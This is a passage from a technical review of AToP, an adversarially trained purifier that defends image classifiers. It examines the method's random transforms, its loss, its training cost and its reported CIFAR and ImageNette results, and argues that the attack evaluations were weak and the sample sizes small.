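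The mismatch grows with image size. Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% accuracy on ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 values, so if all of them change by the same amount, the guarantee covers only 0.33/255 per value, less than the smallest step in a stored image. Changing every value by 4/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of 6.1.

A different kind of noise would not solve this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves that the $\ell_\infty$ radius certified with Gaussian noise shrinks at close to the slowest possible rate as the number of pixel values grows. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) shows that any noise distribution able to protect every classifier must eventually overwhelm the picture as that number grows.

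Cohen and colleagues partly answer this by noting that a higher-resolution image of the same scene can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, which exactly offsets the fourfold increase in the square root of the number of pixel values. Higher resolution therefore need not reduce the guarantee per pixel value, provided the class is still visible in the smaller, averaged image.

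For DiffPure at $t^*=0.1$, $\sigma$ is 0.17 on the 0–1 scale. Even a unanimous vote over 100,000 runs would certify a radius of only 0.65, or 3/255 per pixel value. DiffPure normally runs only once, with no vote, so its reported 70.6% accuracy at 8/255 is unproven and depends on how well AutoAttack searched for the worst case.

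## 2024: training the purifier through a frozen classifier

DiffPure uses a pre-trained diffusion model without further training. AToP, which Lin and colleagues presented at ICLR 2024, also starts from a pre-trained generative model but trains it further. Lin and colleagues explain on their conference poster that a pre-trained purifier isn't robust itself and isn't good enough for classification. It has learned to produce plausible images, but it has never seen an attack or had to preserve the details that a particular classifier needs. AToP trains the purifier with the classifier's loss, as Liao and colleagues had done with their guided denoiser, but first corrupts every image with a random transform.

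### From input to answer

The system has three stages:

$$x_t = t(x;\theta_t), \qquad \hat{x} = g(x_t;\theta_g), \qquad y = f(\hat{x};\theta_f)$$

Here $t$ is the random transform, $g$ the purifier and $f$ the classifier. The defender sets $\theta_t$ by hand, takes $\theta_f$ from an existing classifier, and trains only $\theta_g$.

Suppose an attacker has changed each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. In the version that gave Lin and colleagues their best results, the transform first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 64 on the same scale. It then divides the picture into 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels and blanks about 16 of them. The purifier turns the result into a complete picture, which the classifier labels. A second run on the same attacked picture would draw different noise and a different mask, so the label could change.

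### The three random transforms

AToP's simplest transform, RT1, only hides parts of the picture:

$$x_t = m \odot x$$

The mask $m$ is 0 in the hidden patches and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. Each patch is an eighth as wide as the picture, and the missing rate is 0.25. ME-Net deleted single pixels instead of patches. Masking leaves the attacker's change intact in the visible three quarters of the picture. Lin and colleagues enlarged some patches of a purified photograph and found that the change was still there.

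RT2 adds noise $\eta$ before masking:

$$x_t = m \odot (x + \eta), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 0.25^2 I)$$

The noise in each pixel value is typically eight times as large as an 8/255 change, and Lin and colleagues say that it removes small perturbations from the visible areas too. It hides them better than DiffPure's noise does, but not completely. An 8/255 change to the 2,304 visible values of a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.51, which is six standard deviations of the noise, compared with ten for DiffPure at its usual setting. Someone who knew both the clean and the attacked version could still tell which one had been noised and masked, with about one error in 770.

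RT3 replaces every pixel. It covers the noisy image with four masks in turn, and each patch is missing from exactly one of them. The purifier fills in the holes each time, and the defence keeps only the pixels it filled in:

$$x_t^i = m_i \odot (x+\eta), \qquad x_g^i = g(x_t^i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} (1-m_i) \odot x_g^i$$

If the first mask hides the top left corner, the final picture takes that corner from the first run. In the other three runs, the corner is visible and helps the purifier fill in other patches.

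This procedure comes from *Trust-No-Pixel* (Ughini, Samele and Matteucci, 2022). The purifier infers each missing patch from the visible ones, so its output still depends on the attacked image, although *Trust-No-Pixel* describes the procedure as erasing the whole image and reconstructing it from scratch. An attacker can't set a value in the output directly, but can influence it through the surrounding patches. The formula adds the noise once, before applying the four masks, so the four runs together use the entire noisy image, whereas RT2 leaves out a quarter of it.

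Lin and colleagues show a clean photograph and its attacked version after RT3, and the two purified pictures look almost identical. This is weak evidence that the attack is gone, because adversarial changes are already hard to see before purification. Both pictures have also lost much of their detail. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that stronger transforms remove more of the picture along with the attack, and that this limits how robust the system can become.

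### A GAN inpainter and a masked autoencoder

Lin and colleagues tested AToP with two purifiers. One is DeepFill, an inpainting model they took from *Trust-No-Pixel*, which fills in missing parts of images. Their code uses a reimplementation of its second version, DeepFillv2. DeepFill is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. AToP uses the generator as the purifier.

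The other purifier is an autoencoder by Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification*. They trained it on ImageNet pictures, adding Gaussian noise at a level of 0.25 and hiding 75% of the patches. An encoder summarises the visible patches, and a decoder reconstructs the entire picture from this summary. The loss is the mean squared difference from the clean original over all patches, visible and hidden, so the model learns both to remove noise and to fill in missing patches. AToP uses the same noise level but hides only 25% of the patches.

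After training, Wu and colleagues discarded the decoder and turned the encoder into a classifier for randomized smoothing. Their largest model certified 73.6% of ImageNet images at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, slightly more than the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues had reached with a diffusion model. AToP also uses the decoder, because its classifier takes an image as input. The certificates don't extend to AToP, because they apply to a vote over many noisy copies of an image.

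### The loss, term by term

Write $x' = x + \delta$ for the attacked image and $\hat{x}' = g(t(x'))$ for the purified result. With the GAN purifier, AToP minimises

$$L_{\theta_g} = \mathbb{E}[D(x')] - \mathbb{E}[D(\hat{x}')] + \mathbb{E}\,\|x' - \hat{x}'\|_1 + \lambda \max_{\delta}\, \mathrm{CE}\big(y, f(\hat{x}')\big)$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$. The first three terms are DeepFill's original loss, and the last is the addition.

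The discriminator $D$ scores how real each image looks. It is trained to widen the gap between $D(x')$ and $D(\hat{x}')$, while the purifier is trained to narrow it by making its output look more real. Only $D(\hat{x}')$ depends on the purifier, so $D(x')$ doesn't affect the purifier's gradient. These terms favour realistic images of any kind, so a convincing dog can score as highly as a convincing cat even if the original image showed a cat.

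The $\ell_1$ term sums the absolute differences between the output and the target image. Minimising it pushes the output towards that particular image, but the term weights all pixels equally, so a small error that changes the predicted class adds no more to the loss than a harmless error of the same size. The pixel loss that Liao and colleagues abandoned had the same weakness.

The last term is the cross-entropy between the correct label $y$ and the classifier's output, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. It is 0.11 when that probability is 90%, and 4.6 when it is 1%. The gradient passes back through the classifier's frozen layers and gives the direction in which each pixel of the purifier's output should change to make the correct class more probable.

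With the autoencoder, the squared error of Wu and colleagues replaces the first three terms, and the classification term stays the same. In both cases there is also a version without an attack, which Lin and colleagues set out in their slides. It fine-tunes the purifier on clean images:

$$L_{\theta_g} = L_{\text{gen}}(x, \theta_g) + \lambda\, L_{\text{cls}}(x, y, \theta_g, \theta_f)$$

Here $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the purifier's original loss and $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss. This version trains the purifier to repair the damage from the transform in a way that helps the classifier label the result correctly, but it isn't adversarial training.

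### The attacked image as the target

A denoiser normally learns to recover the original image from a damaged one. The AToP loss, as printed, instead compares the purifier's output with the attacked image $x'$, so it rewards the purifier for restoring the attacker's change.

The $x'$ in the generative loss is probably not a misprint, since the paper, slides and poster all use it. The group's follow-up, *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024), restates the loss in the same form and explicitly changes $x'$ back to $x$. But when Lin and colleagues explain the $\ell_1$ term in the AToP paper, they write it with $x$ and say it encourages the purifier to restore the original.

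They give two reasons why the purifier should not learn to reproduce attacks. A strong enough transform destroys the perturbation, so the purifier has nothing to copy, and the classification term penalises any output that the classifier gets wrong. On their reading, the purifier may therefore reconstruct the perturbation only to the extent that the classifier still gives the correct answer.

The first reason assumes that the purifier can't predict the perturbation from the rest of the image. Suppose the transform hides a pixel whose clean value is 0.50. If the attack raises such pixels in half the training images and lowers them in the other half, 0.50 is a good guess. But if the attack nearly always raises pixels with similar surroundings, 0.53 gives a lower $\ell_1$ term, and the purifier learns to add the attacker's change without seeing it. FGSM computes its changes from the image and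 the model, so some of them may well be predictable.

The second reason depends on the relative size of the terms. The printed formula sums the $\ell_1$ error over all pixel values, though software often averages it. Under an 8/255 attack, returning a perfectly clean CIFAR-10 picture would give an $\ell_1$ term of about 96 if the error is summed over the picture's 3,072 values, or about 0.031 if it is averaged. Returning the attacked picture would make the $\ell_1$ term zero, but if it left the correct class with a probability of 1%, the classification term would add $0.1 \times 4.6 = 0.46$. With the average, the total loss would therefore be much lower if the purifier returned the clean picture. With the sum, the classification term would hardly matter.

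Using the clean image as the target would avoid the problem. In the follow-up, Lin and colleagues note that training the generator on adversarial examples can reduce clean accuracy. They propose computing both the generative and classification losses on clean images, and penalising the difference between the classifier's outputs for the purified clean and purified attacked images. TRADES divides its loss between accuracy and robustness in much the same way.

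A similar question arises for the discriminator, because $x'$ also replaces the real image in $D(x')$. If the discriminator keeps learning during fine-tuning, it learns to accept attacked images as real. Lin and colleagues describe the discriminator's role "during training" in the published paper, but "during pre-training" in an earlier version. Their algorithm updates only the purifier.

### The training loop

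The algorithm starts by loading a pre-trained classifier and a pre-trained purifier. It then repeats these steps in every epoch:

1. Alter each training image $x$ with FGSM to produce $x'$.
2. Pass $x'$ through the transform, purifier and classifier, and compute the loss.
3. Pass the gradient back through the classifier to the purifier, and update only $\theta_g$.

The algorithm doesn't specify whether the FGSM gradient comes from the classifier alone or from the whole system. The $\max_\delta$ in the loss implies the whole system, since the classification loss includes the transform and the purifier. An attack on the whole system adapts as the purifier learns. Because the classifier never changes, FGSM on the classifier alone would produce the same adversarial examples in every epoch, and training would have the same weakness that made the guided denoiser so easy to break.

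FGSM takes only one step, so it approximates the maximum in the loss poorly. ME-Net used seven PGD steps in training and still failed against an attack that averaged over its random masks. Mądry and colleagues also found that classifiers trained only on FGSM examples with a large $\epsilon$ did not resist PGD. AToP's random transform varies the purifier's input each time, which may make it harder for the purifier to fit one narrow set of examples. But the transform also makes the attack less accurate, because a gradient computed with one draw of noise and one mask may be wrong for the next.

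### Why the transform and the fine-tuning should help

Lin and colleagues intend the transform to destroy any perturbation, whatever attack produced it, and so protect against unseen attacks. They intend fine-tuning to restore the class content that the transform removes and to make the system more robust to known attacks, but they offer no proof that either part works as intended.

The argument for the transform requires $t(x+\delta)$ to have the same distribution as $t(x)$ for every change an attacker could make. RT2 does not meet this condition, since it leaves clean and attacked versions six standard deviations apart at 8/255. If the condition held, the purifier would receive the same kind of input with or without the attack, and no attack could reduce accuracy. The difference may be larger for other attacks. For example, a spatial attack that moves the edge of an object can change the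 pixels along it by far more than 8/255, so the same noise masks less of the change.

A perfect transform would also make it pointless to train on adversarial examples, because the purifier could not distinguish them from clean images. Lin and colleagues got the best clean accuracy by fine-tuning on clean images and the best robust accuracy by fine-tuning on attacked ones, so some of the attack must have survived the transform. The purifier can learn to counter the part that survives, but it may also specialise in the attack used for training.

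The argument for the classification loss is that many complete images are compatible with the same damaged one. If noise and missing patches leave an animal that could be a cat or a dog, the discriminator would accept a realistic image of either, but the classification loss favours the one that matches the label. The purifier still can't recover information that the transform has erased. It can only infer the class from what remains and generate an image that the classifier will recognise.

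Lin and colleagues noticed that the fine-tuned purifier's outputs contain extra information that improves classification, while less of the perturbation remains. This information could be real visual evidence, such as a clearer outline of the cat, or a faint pattern that pushes this particular classifier towards "cat", like the patterns Liao and colleagues found in their denoiser's output. An attacker could try to redirect such a pattern.

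They also argue that leaving the classifier untouched reduces the risk of overfitting to particular attacks. But the purifier and classifier form one deep network, and AToP adversarially trains its early layers, which can still overfit to the training attack. Those layers may also adapt to the classifier behind them, so the purifier might need fine-tuning again for a new classifier. The guided denoiser did transfer to a second classifier, but only in tests where the attacker ignored the denoiser.

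Before AToP, other purifiers were trained on adversarial examples with a loss that compares the purified image with the original. Lin and colleagues say that these purifiers mainly learned the patterns of specific attacks, and that a classification loss is "essentially more robust". They don't derive this claim. The expectation is reasonable because the classification loss measures the error the defender wants to prevent, but it doesn't follow that the purifier will handle other attacks any better.

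The AToP paper cites only one theorem, by Cohen and colleagues, to support adding Gaussian noise. The theorem doesn't cover AToP because it requires a vote over many runs, and AToP purifies and classifies each image only once. Voting over many runs with RT2 would qualify, but at a noise level of 0.25 it would certify robustness only to perturbations well below 8/255, as with the certificates of Carlini and colleagues.

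### Training cost

Lin and colleagues first tried to fine-tune a diffusion model. Generating 1,000 images and training on them took 144 minutes, compared with 62 seconds for the GAN under the same settings. At those rates, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take five days with the diffusion model and about 52 minutes with the GAN.

Ordinary diffusion training adds a random amount of noise to an image and trains the network to predict that noise in a single pass. But AToP's classification loss needs a finished image, so every training image has to go through the whole reverse process, which takes 100 network passes at DiffPure's usual CIFAR-10 setting. The gradient then has to pass back through all of them, and an FGSM attack on the whole system requires the same calculation again.

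AToP is therefore practical only with fast purifiers, and Lin and colleagues name the computation needed to train larger ones as its main limitation. The GAN is fast enough to allow a stronger training attack. FGSM training needs two gradient calculations per image, one for the attack and one for the update. Seven PGD steps, each averaged over 20 random transforms, would raise that to 141. If these calculations take up most of the time, training on 1,000 images would take about 73 minutes, roughly half as long as the diffusion model took with FGSM.

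## What the AToP experiments measured

In its published tests, AToP classified more attacked images correctly than either adversarial training or DiffPure. Lin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They fine-tuned the purifier on FGSM examples and placed it in front of ordinary pre-trained classifiers. Most of the results are for the GAN purifier with RT2, the transform that adds noise and then hides a quarter of the patches. The main attack was AutoAttack with EOT, which averages gradients over several random transforms. Such attacks are slow, so they used 512 random test images, as Nie and colleagues did for DiffPure.

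### Results under AutoAttack

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, AToP with a WideResNet-28-10 classified 90.62% of clean images and 72.85% of attacked images correctly. The table gives clean and robust accuracy for this and the other main tests. Its adversarial training column gives results for the most robust network in the paper's comparison that was trained without outside photographs.

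| Dataset and limit | Classifier | Adversarial training | DiffPure | AToP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.50 / 65.24 | 89.02 / 70.64 | 90.62 / 72.85 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74 / 66.60 | 90.07 / 71.29 | 91.99 / 76.37 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.79 / 78.32 | 91.03 / 78.58 | 90.62 / 80.47 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 90.90 / 74.03 | 92.68 / 80.60 | 91.99 / 81.35 |
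| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 73.85 / 39.18 | – | 74.61 / 43.55 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 / 42.67 | – | 76.95 / 44.44 |

AToP has the highest robust accuracy in every row. It also has the highest clean accuracy in the $\ell_\infty$ rows, but not in the $\ell_2$ rows.

The CIFAR-10 comparison omits a strong competitor that Lin and colleagues include for CIFAR-100, the WideResNet-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained with generated images in 2023. On CIFAR-10, that method reached 93.3% clean and 70.7% robust accuracy. Including it would cut AToP's lead in robust accuracy over adversarial training on that network from 9.8 points to 5.7, and AToP's clean accuracy is 1.3 points lower. Against $\ell_2$ changes of about 0.5, Wang and colleagues' network reached 84.9% robust accuracy, 3.5 points above AToP.

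AToP also lowers clean accuracy more than Lin and colleagues' slides suggest. They describe its clean accuracy as roughly equal to that of an undefended model, which they put at about 94%. But putting AToP in front of a ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy from 94.8% to 89.1%, so it misclassified about twice as many clean images. Adversarial training at 8/255 reduced accuracy further on the same architecture, to 86.8%.

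### How much the fine-tuning adds

The clearest evidence that AToP's training helps comes from comparing each purifier before and after training. All figures below are robust accuracies under AutoAttack with a WideResNet-28-10.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, pre-trained only | 59.57% | 63.69% | 38.89% |
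| GAN, with AToP | 72.85% | 80.47% | 43.55% |
| Autoencoder, pre-trained only | 44.73% | 45.12% | 38.48% |
| Autoencoder, with AToP | 59.18% | 65.43% | 40.23% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255 by 13.3 points with the GAN and 14.5 with the autoencoder. The gains were larger against $\ell_2$ changes, although the training attack, FGSM, produces $\ell_\infty$ changes. This is some evidence that the purifier did not specialise only in its training attack. On CIFAR-100 the gains were much smaller, and the autoencoder's 1.8 points amount to nine images out of 512.

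These gains combine two effects, because AToP fine-tunes the purifier with the classifier's loss, which pre-training did not use, and does so on attacked images. Fine-tuning on clean images with the same loss would isolate the effect of the loss. With a ResNet-18, Lin and colleagues got better robust accuracy from adversarial examples than from clean images, so the adversarial examples do contribute something, but the AutoAttack comparison doesn't show how much.

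### The three transforms compared

Further experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 separate the effect of the transform from that of the training. The attacks are FGSM, PGD with 20 and 1,000 steps, and CW with 100 steps, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255. CW, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, tries to raise a wrong class's score above the correct class's.

| Transform | Purifier | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-1000 | CW-100 |
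|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT1: mask | pre-trained only | 93.36% | 16.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 21.09% |
| RT1: mask | with AToP | 93.36% | 91.99% | 36.72% | 39.45% | 87.89% |
| RT2: noise and mask | pre-trained only | 84.18% | 55.08% | 70.90% | 67.97% | 87.70% |
| RT2: noise and mask | with AToP | 90.04% | 89.84% | 84.57% | 84.38% | 88.87% |
| RT3: every pixel replaced | pre-trained only | 75.98% | 67.97% | 70.70% | 70.31% | 75.20% |
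| RT3: every pixel replaced | with AToP | 80.02% | 70.90% | 72.07% | 73.44% | 76.56% |

Adding noise reduces clean accuracy by about nine points compared with masking alone, and AToP recovers nearly six of them, raising it from 84.18% to 90.04%. RT3 destroys more of the image, and its clean accuracy is only 80.02% even after training. Training adds 1.4 points to its accuracy under 20-step PGD.

With RT1, a transform that does too little, the trained purifier keeps 91.99% accuracy under FGSM, the attack it trained on, but only 36.72% under 20-step PGD. This drop is much like that of the FGSM-trained classifiers of Mądry and colleagues. With RT2, the gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD is about five percentage points. The difference between RT1 and RT2 is the paper's best support for the idea that a destructive transform stops the purifier from specialising in the training attack, although it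 depends on PGD being effective against RT2.

On ImageNette with a ResNet-34, AToP raised RT2's clean accuracy from 84.18% to 90.23% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 77.54% to 82.03%. The gain under the same attack was larger with RT3, from 64.26% to 75.98%. With RT1, AToP lowered clean accuracy from 91.99% to 89.84%, the only drop in clean accuracy in either set of ablations.

Lin and colleagues also replaced the ordinary ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one. The combination was more robust but less accurate on clean images. This gain is hard to attribute to the purifier, because an adversarially trained classifier keeps part of its accuracy under attack without one. Croce and colleagues tested four purifiers with robust classifiers, and none helped.

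### Unseen attacks

The tests on unseen attacks use the ResNet-50 architecture and settings of Laidlaw and colleagues, who also developed perceptual training. The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ columns show results under AutoAttack.

| Defence | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 1 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Perceptual training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
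| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| AToP | 89.1% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 56.4% |

AToP is 54 percentage points more accurate than $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training against $\ell_2$ changes, and 52 points more accurate against StAdv, the spatial attack. Its accuracy under StAdv is also slightly higher than the 53.9% of a classifier trained against that attack.

DiffPure does almost as well as AToP without training on any attack. Most of AToP's advantage over adversarial training therefore seems to come from purification, and AToP's contribution could be as small as the one to three points that separate it from DiffPure. The $\ell_\infty$ attack also isn't unseen in the usual sense, because AutoAttack searches more thoroughly than FGSM but for the same kind of change that the purifier was trained on.

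The comparison lacks a row for the GAN purifier before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether training on FGSM examples helps or harms the purifier against other kinds of attack. In the earlier AutoAttack results, training helped by 16.8 points for $\ell_2$ changes of 0.5. Its effect on robustness to spatial attacks, which are the harder test, is still unknown.

The StAdv figure may also be too high. Lin and colleagues describe using EOT with AutoAttack, but for the StAdv test they cite the settings of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose adversarially trained classifiers have no random components. If the StAdv attack used only one draw of noise and one mask at each step, its gradients were unreliable.

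### Sampling error

With only 512 test images, several of AToP's leads could be due to chance. For a robust accuracy of 72.85%, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7285 \times 0.2715}{512}} = 0.039$$

or 3.9 percentage points either way. DiffPure's result has a similar margin, and the margin for the difference between two independent samples of this size is about 5.5 points. AToP leads DiffPure by 2.2 points with the smaller WideResNet and by 5.1 with the larger one. On the ResNet-50, it leads by 1.2, 2.5 and 1.4 points on the three attacks. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance.

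If both defences had been tested on the same 512 images, the margin would be smaller, because an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Calculating that smaller margin would require each defence's result on each image.

The clean accuracies seem to come from small samples too, since 90.62% matches 464 correct images out of 512. In a sample of that size, AToP's 1.6-point lead over DiffPure would be about eight images.

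This objection does not apply to the larger effects. Fine-tuning's 13.3-point gain on CIFAR-10 and the 7.6-point lead over adversarial training with the smaller WideResNet both exceed their margins of error. On CIFAR-100, the 4.4-point lead with the smaller network is about equal to the margin of error on AToP's result alone, and the 1.8-point lead with the larger network is well below it.

Testing on more images would reduce the sampling error, but not the error from an attack missing adversarial examples that exist.

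### Signs that the ablation attacks were weak

The attacks in the ablations treated the purifier's gradient as the identity, the simplest form of BPDA. In the first version of the paper, Lin and colleagues call this "equivalent to attacking the classifier model". That description fits a correct BPDA attack only on the backward pass, because the forward pass still runs the purifier. If the attacks also skipped the purifier on the forward pass, the results provide little evidence about the defence's robustness.

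Even a correct BPDA attack is a poor choice against AToP because AToP's purifier, unlike PixelDefend, changes its input a great deal. The purifier receives a picture with heavy noise and a quarter of it missing, so its output at one pixel depends strongly on the surrounding pixels. An attacker also doesn't need BPDA's approximation, since adding noise and applying a mask are differentiable operations and the GAN is an ordinary network. The attacker can compute the exact gradient for each random draw, as Croce and colleagues did for Yoon and colleagues' purifier.

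Twenty steps of PGD should do at least as much damage as one step of FGSM, but they did less in seven of the twelve settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, which suggests that the PGD attack was not working properly. The gap was widest for the pre-trained purifier with RT2 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 55.08% under FGSM and 70.90% under 20-step PGD. A possible reason is that FGSM changes every pixel value by the full amount, which leaves a coarse pattern that survives the noise. PGD refines its pattern using the gradients it computes, and if those gradients don't account for the purifier, the next draw of noise and the reconstruction may erase most of that refinement.

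With the pre-trained purifier and RT2, accuracy was unexpectedly higher under the CW attack (87.70%) than on clean images (84.18%). The random transform makes results vary from run to run, which might explain the difference of 18 images, but in that case the attack had no measurable effect. Accuracy on ImageNette was also higher under CW (86.52%) than on clean images (84.18%).

Extra steps didn't help the attacker much either. With RT1 and AToP on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 36.72% after 20 steps of PGD to 39.45% after 1,000. On ImageNette, it rose from 45.12% to 47.07%. Random variation could explain increases of this size, but it is less likely to hide the effect of fifty times as many steps if those steps were strengthening the attack. An attack adequate for testing the defence should not become weaker as it runs for longer.

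It is also unclear whether these attacks averaged over the random transforms (EOT). The first version of the paper doesn't mention EOT in the ablations. The later version says the ablations used it with 20 iterations, but every FGSM and PGD accuracy at 8/255 is unchanged to two decimal places. Rerunning the tests on a random defence would almost certainly have changed some of them, so Lin and colleagues must have kept the old figures. Either the original tests used EOT and the first version didn't mention it, or only the tests added later used it.

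The omission would matter, because *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports that a purifier's robust accuracy under a BPDA attack fell from 76.46% to 67.60% between the smallest and largest number of noise samples tested. That purifier used the same noise level as AToP, 0.25. It needed less noise to resist an attack on the classifier alone than to resist BPDA with EOT, so a defender who tunes the transform against the simpler attack will choose too little noise. Lin and colleagues set AToP's noise level after running their own experiments.

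### The test that did average over transforms

The later version of the paper adds a PGD attack with EOT at an $\ell_2$ limit of 1.0. The table gives the accuracies after 20 steps of this attack, again with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the last column shows how far each falls below the clean accuracy.

| Transform | Purifier | Clean | Under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT1 | pre-trained only | 93.36% | 15.04% | 78.3 |
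| RT1 | with AToP | 93.36% | 22.46% | 70.9 |
| RT2 | pre-trained only | 84.18% | 63.09% | 21.1 |
| RT2 | with AToP | 90.04% | 68.75% | 21.3 |
| RT3 | pre-trained only | 75.98% | 26.17% | 49.8 |
| RT3 | with AToP | 80.02% | 41.60% | 38.4 |

RT3 does far worse here than in the $\ell_\infty$ ablation, where it kept 72.07% accuracy with AToP. It is also 27 points behind RT2, although Lin and colleagues expect stronger transforms to increase robustness. The two tests differ in both the type of perturbation and the averaging. However, AToP with RT2 and DiffPure each had similar accuracy under AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ limit of 1, so the $\ell_2$ limit alone probably doesn't explain a drop of 30 points. The earlier attack may have been ineffective against the four random reconstructions that RT3 combines.

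For RT2, fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack by 5.7 points and clean accuracy by 5.9. The attack lowered accuracy by about 21 points both before and after training, so on this test AToP made the system better at recognising pictures in general but no better at withstanding an attacker. In the $\ell_\infty$ ablation, however, training reduced the drop in accuracy under 20-step PGD from 13.3 points to 5.5.

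AToP's training may still add resistance. The purifier never trained on $\ell_2$ changes, the sample is small, and fine-tuning did reduce the loss for RT1 and RT3. AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 had also shown a much larger gain with a WideResNet. But all the main results use RT2, and the evidence that training makes it more resistant comes mostly from attacks with doubtful or undocumented gradients.

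Even 68.75% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. This attack used only 20 steps and, judging from the description of the ablations, also replaced the purifier's gradient with the identity. Increasing the steps from 10 to 20 lowered RT3's accuracy with AToP from 46.48% to 41.60%, so more steps might have lowered accuracy further.

### How AutoAttack computed its gradients

The headline results depend on AutoAttack, but Lin and colleagues don't fully document how they set it up. AutoAttack has a standard version, with the four attacks Croce and Hein chose, and a version for random defences. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *ZeroPur* that the random version contains only the two PGD-based attacks, and that most purification papers use it. Lin and colleagues describe AutoAttack as a mixture of white-box and black-box attacks, which fits the standard version, but they also say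 it used EOT, which fits the random one.

A more serious gap is that the paper's first version doesn't specify whether AutoAttack's gradient passed through the purifier, used the identity in its place, or came from the classifier alone. Lin and colleagues' guide to their published code doesn't discuss the attacks. If the gradient passed through the whole system, 72.85% is a reasonable first estimate that a stronger attack might lower. If it came from the classifier alone, the figure has the same flaw as the guided denoiser's original results.

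With RT2 at 8/255, AutoAttack left 59.57% accuracy before fine-tuning and 72.85% after it, 11 to 12 points lower than 20-step PGD in the ablation. The classifiers differ, but AutoAttack probably used more information about the purifier than the ablation attacks did. The $\ell_2$ results at a limit of 1 suggest the opposite. AutoAttack left 73.4% accuracy with a ResNet-50, while plain PGD with EOT left 68.75% with a ResNet-18, even though AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD and should normally be stronger. However, this gap of under five points could also come from the classifiers or the small sample.

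This uncertainty affects the comparison with adversarial training. An adversarially trained classifier is a single network without randomness, so AutoAttack can follow its gradients directly and usually gives a result close to what stronger attacks find. For a random purifier, AutoAttack can greatly overestimate robustness, as it did for DiffPure. AToP's evaluation also seems to use one random purification per attacked image. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue in *DiffHammer* that this understates the risk from an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly.

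### No independent re-test

No other group appears to have published a re-test of AToP. Liu and colleagues include it in their comparison of purifiers, with 90.62% clean and 72.85% robust accuracy. These figures are almost certainly copied from the original paper, because they match it to two decimal places and a new test of a randomised defence would be very unlikely to reproduce both exactly.

Results in the same paper show that such a table can establish little. On ImageNet with a limit of 4/255, a plain Gaussian blur reaches 60.35% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 40.60% for the best adversarially trained network listed. Blurring is deterministic and differentiable, so an attacker who took it into account could compute exact gradients through it. The high score suggests that the attack targeted only the classifier. One of the purification steps in Liu and colleagues' method,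 used alone, also scores higher on attacked images (65.72%) than on clean ones (63.38%), much like AToP's CW results.

A proper test of AToP would take little compute. Lin and colleagues' fine-tuning of the GAN took about 0.03 seconds per gradient calculation. At that rate, a 200-step PGD attack on 512 images would take about 18 hours on one graphics processor, using exact gradients through the transform, purifier and classifier, averaged over 20 random draws. Running the attack on the purifier before and after fine-tuning would show how much of the 13-point gain remains.

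## 2023-2025: how the measured robustness of diffusion purification fell

Several groups have re-tested DiffPure since its publication in 2022. Its measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 71% to about 46%, although the defence did not change. The table is based on *ADBM*, a paper by Li and colleagues that also proposes a purifier of that name. It includes one 2023 result from Chen and colleagues and another from Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. The last row is Li and colleagues' own test.

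| Test of DiffPure | Gradient through the purifier | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | replaced by the identity | 90.49% | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues, as first published | approximate (adjoint method) | 90.07% | 71.29% |
| Chen and colleagues | exact, but too few steps or random samples | 90.97% | 53.52% |
| Lee and Kim | approximate (shortened purifier) | 90.43% | 51.13% |
| ADBM team | exact, 200 steps, 20 random samples per step | 90.49% | 45.83% |

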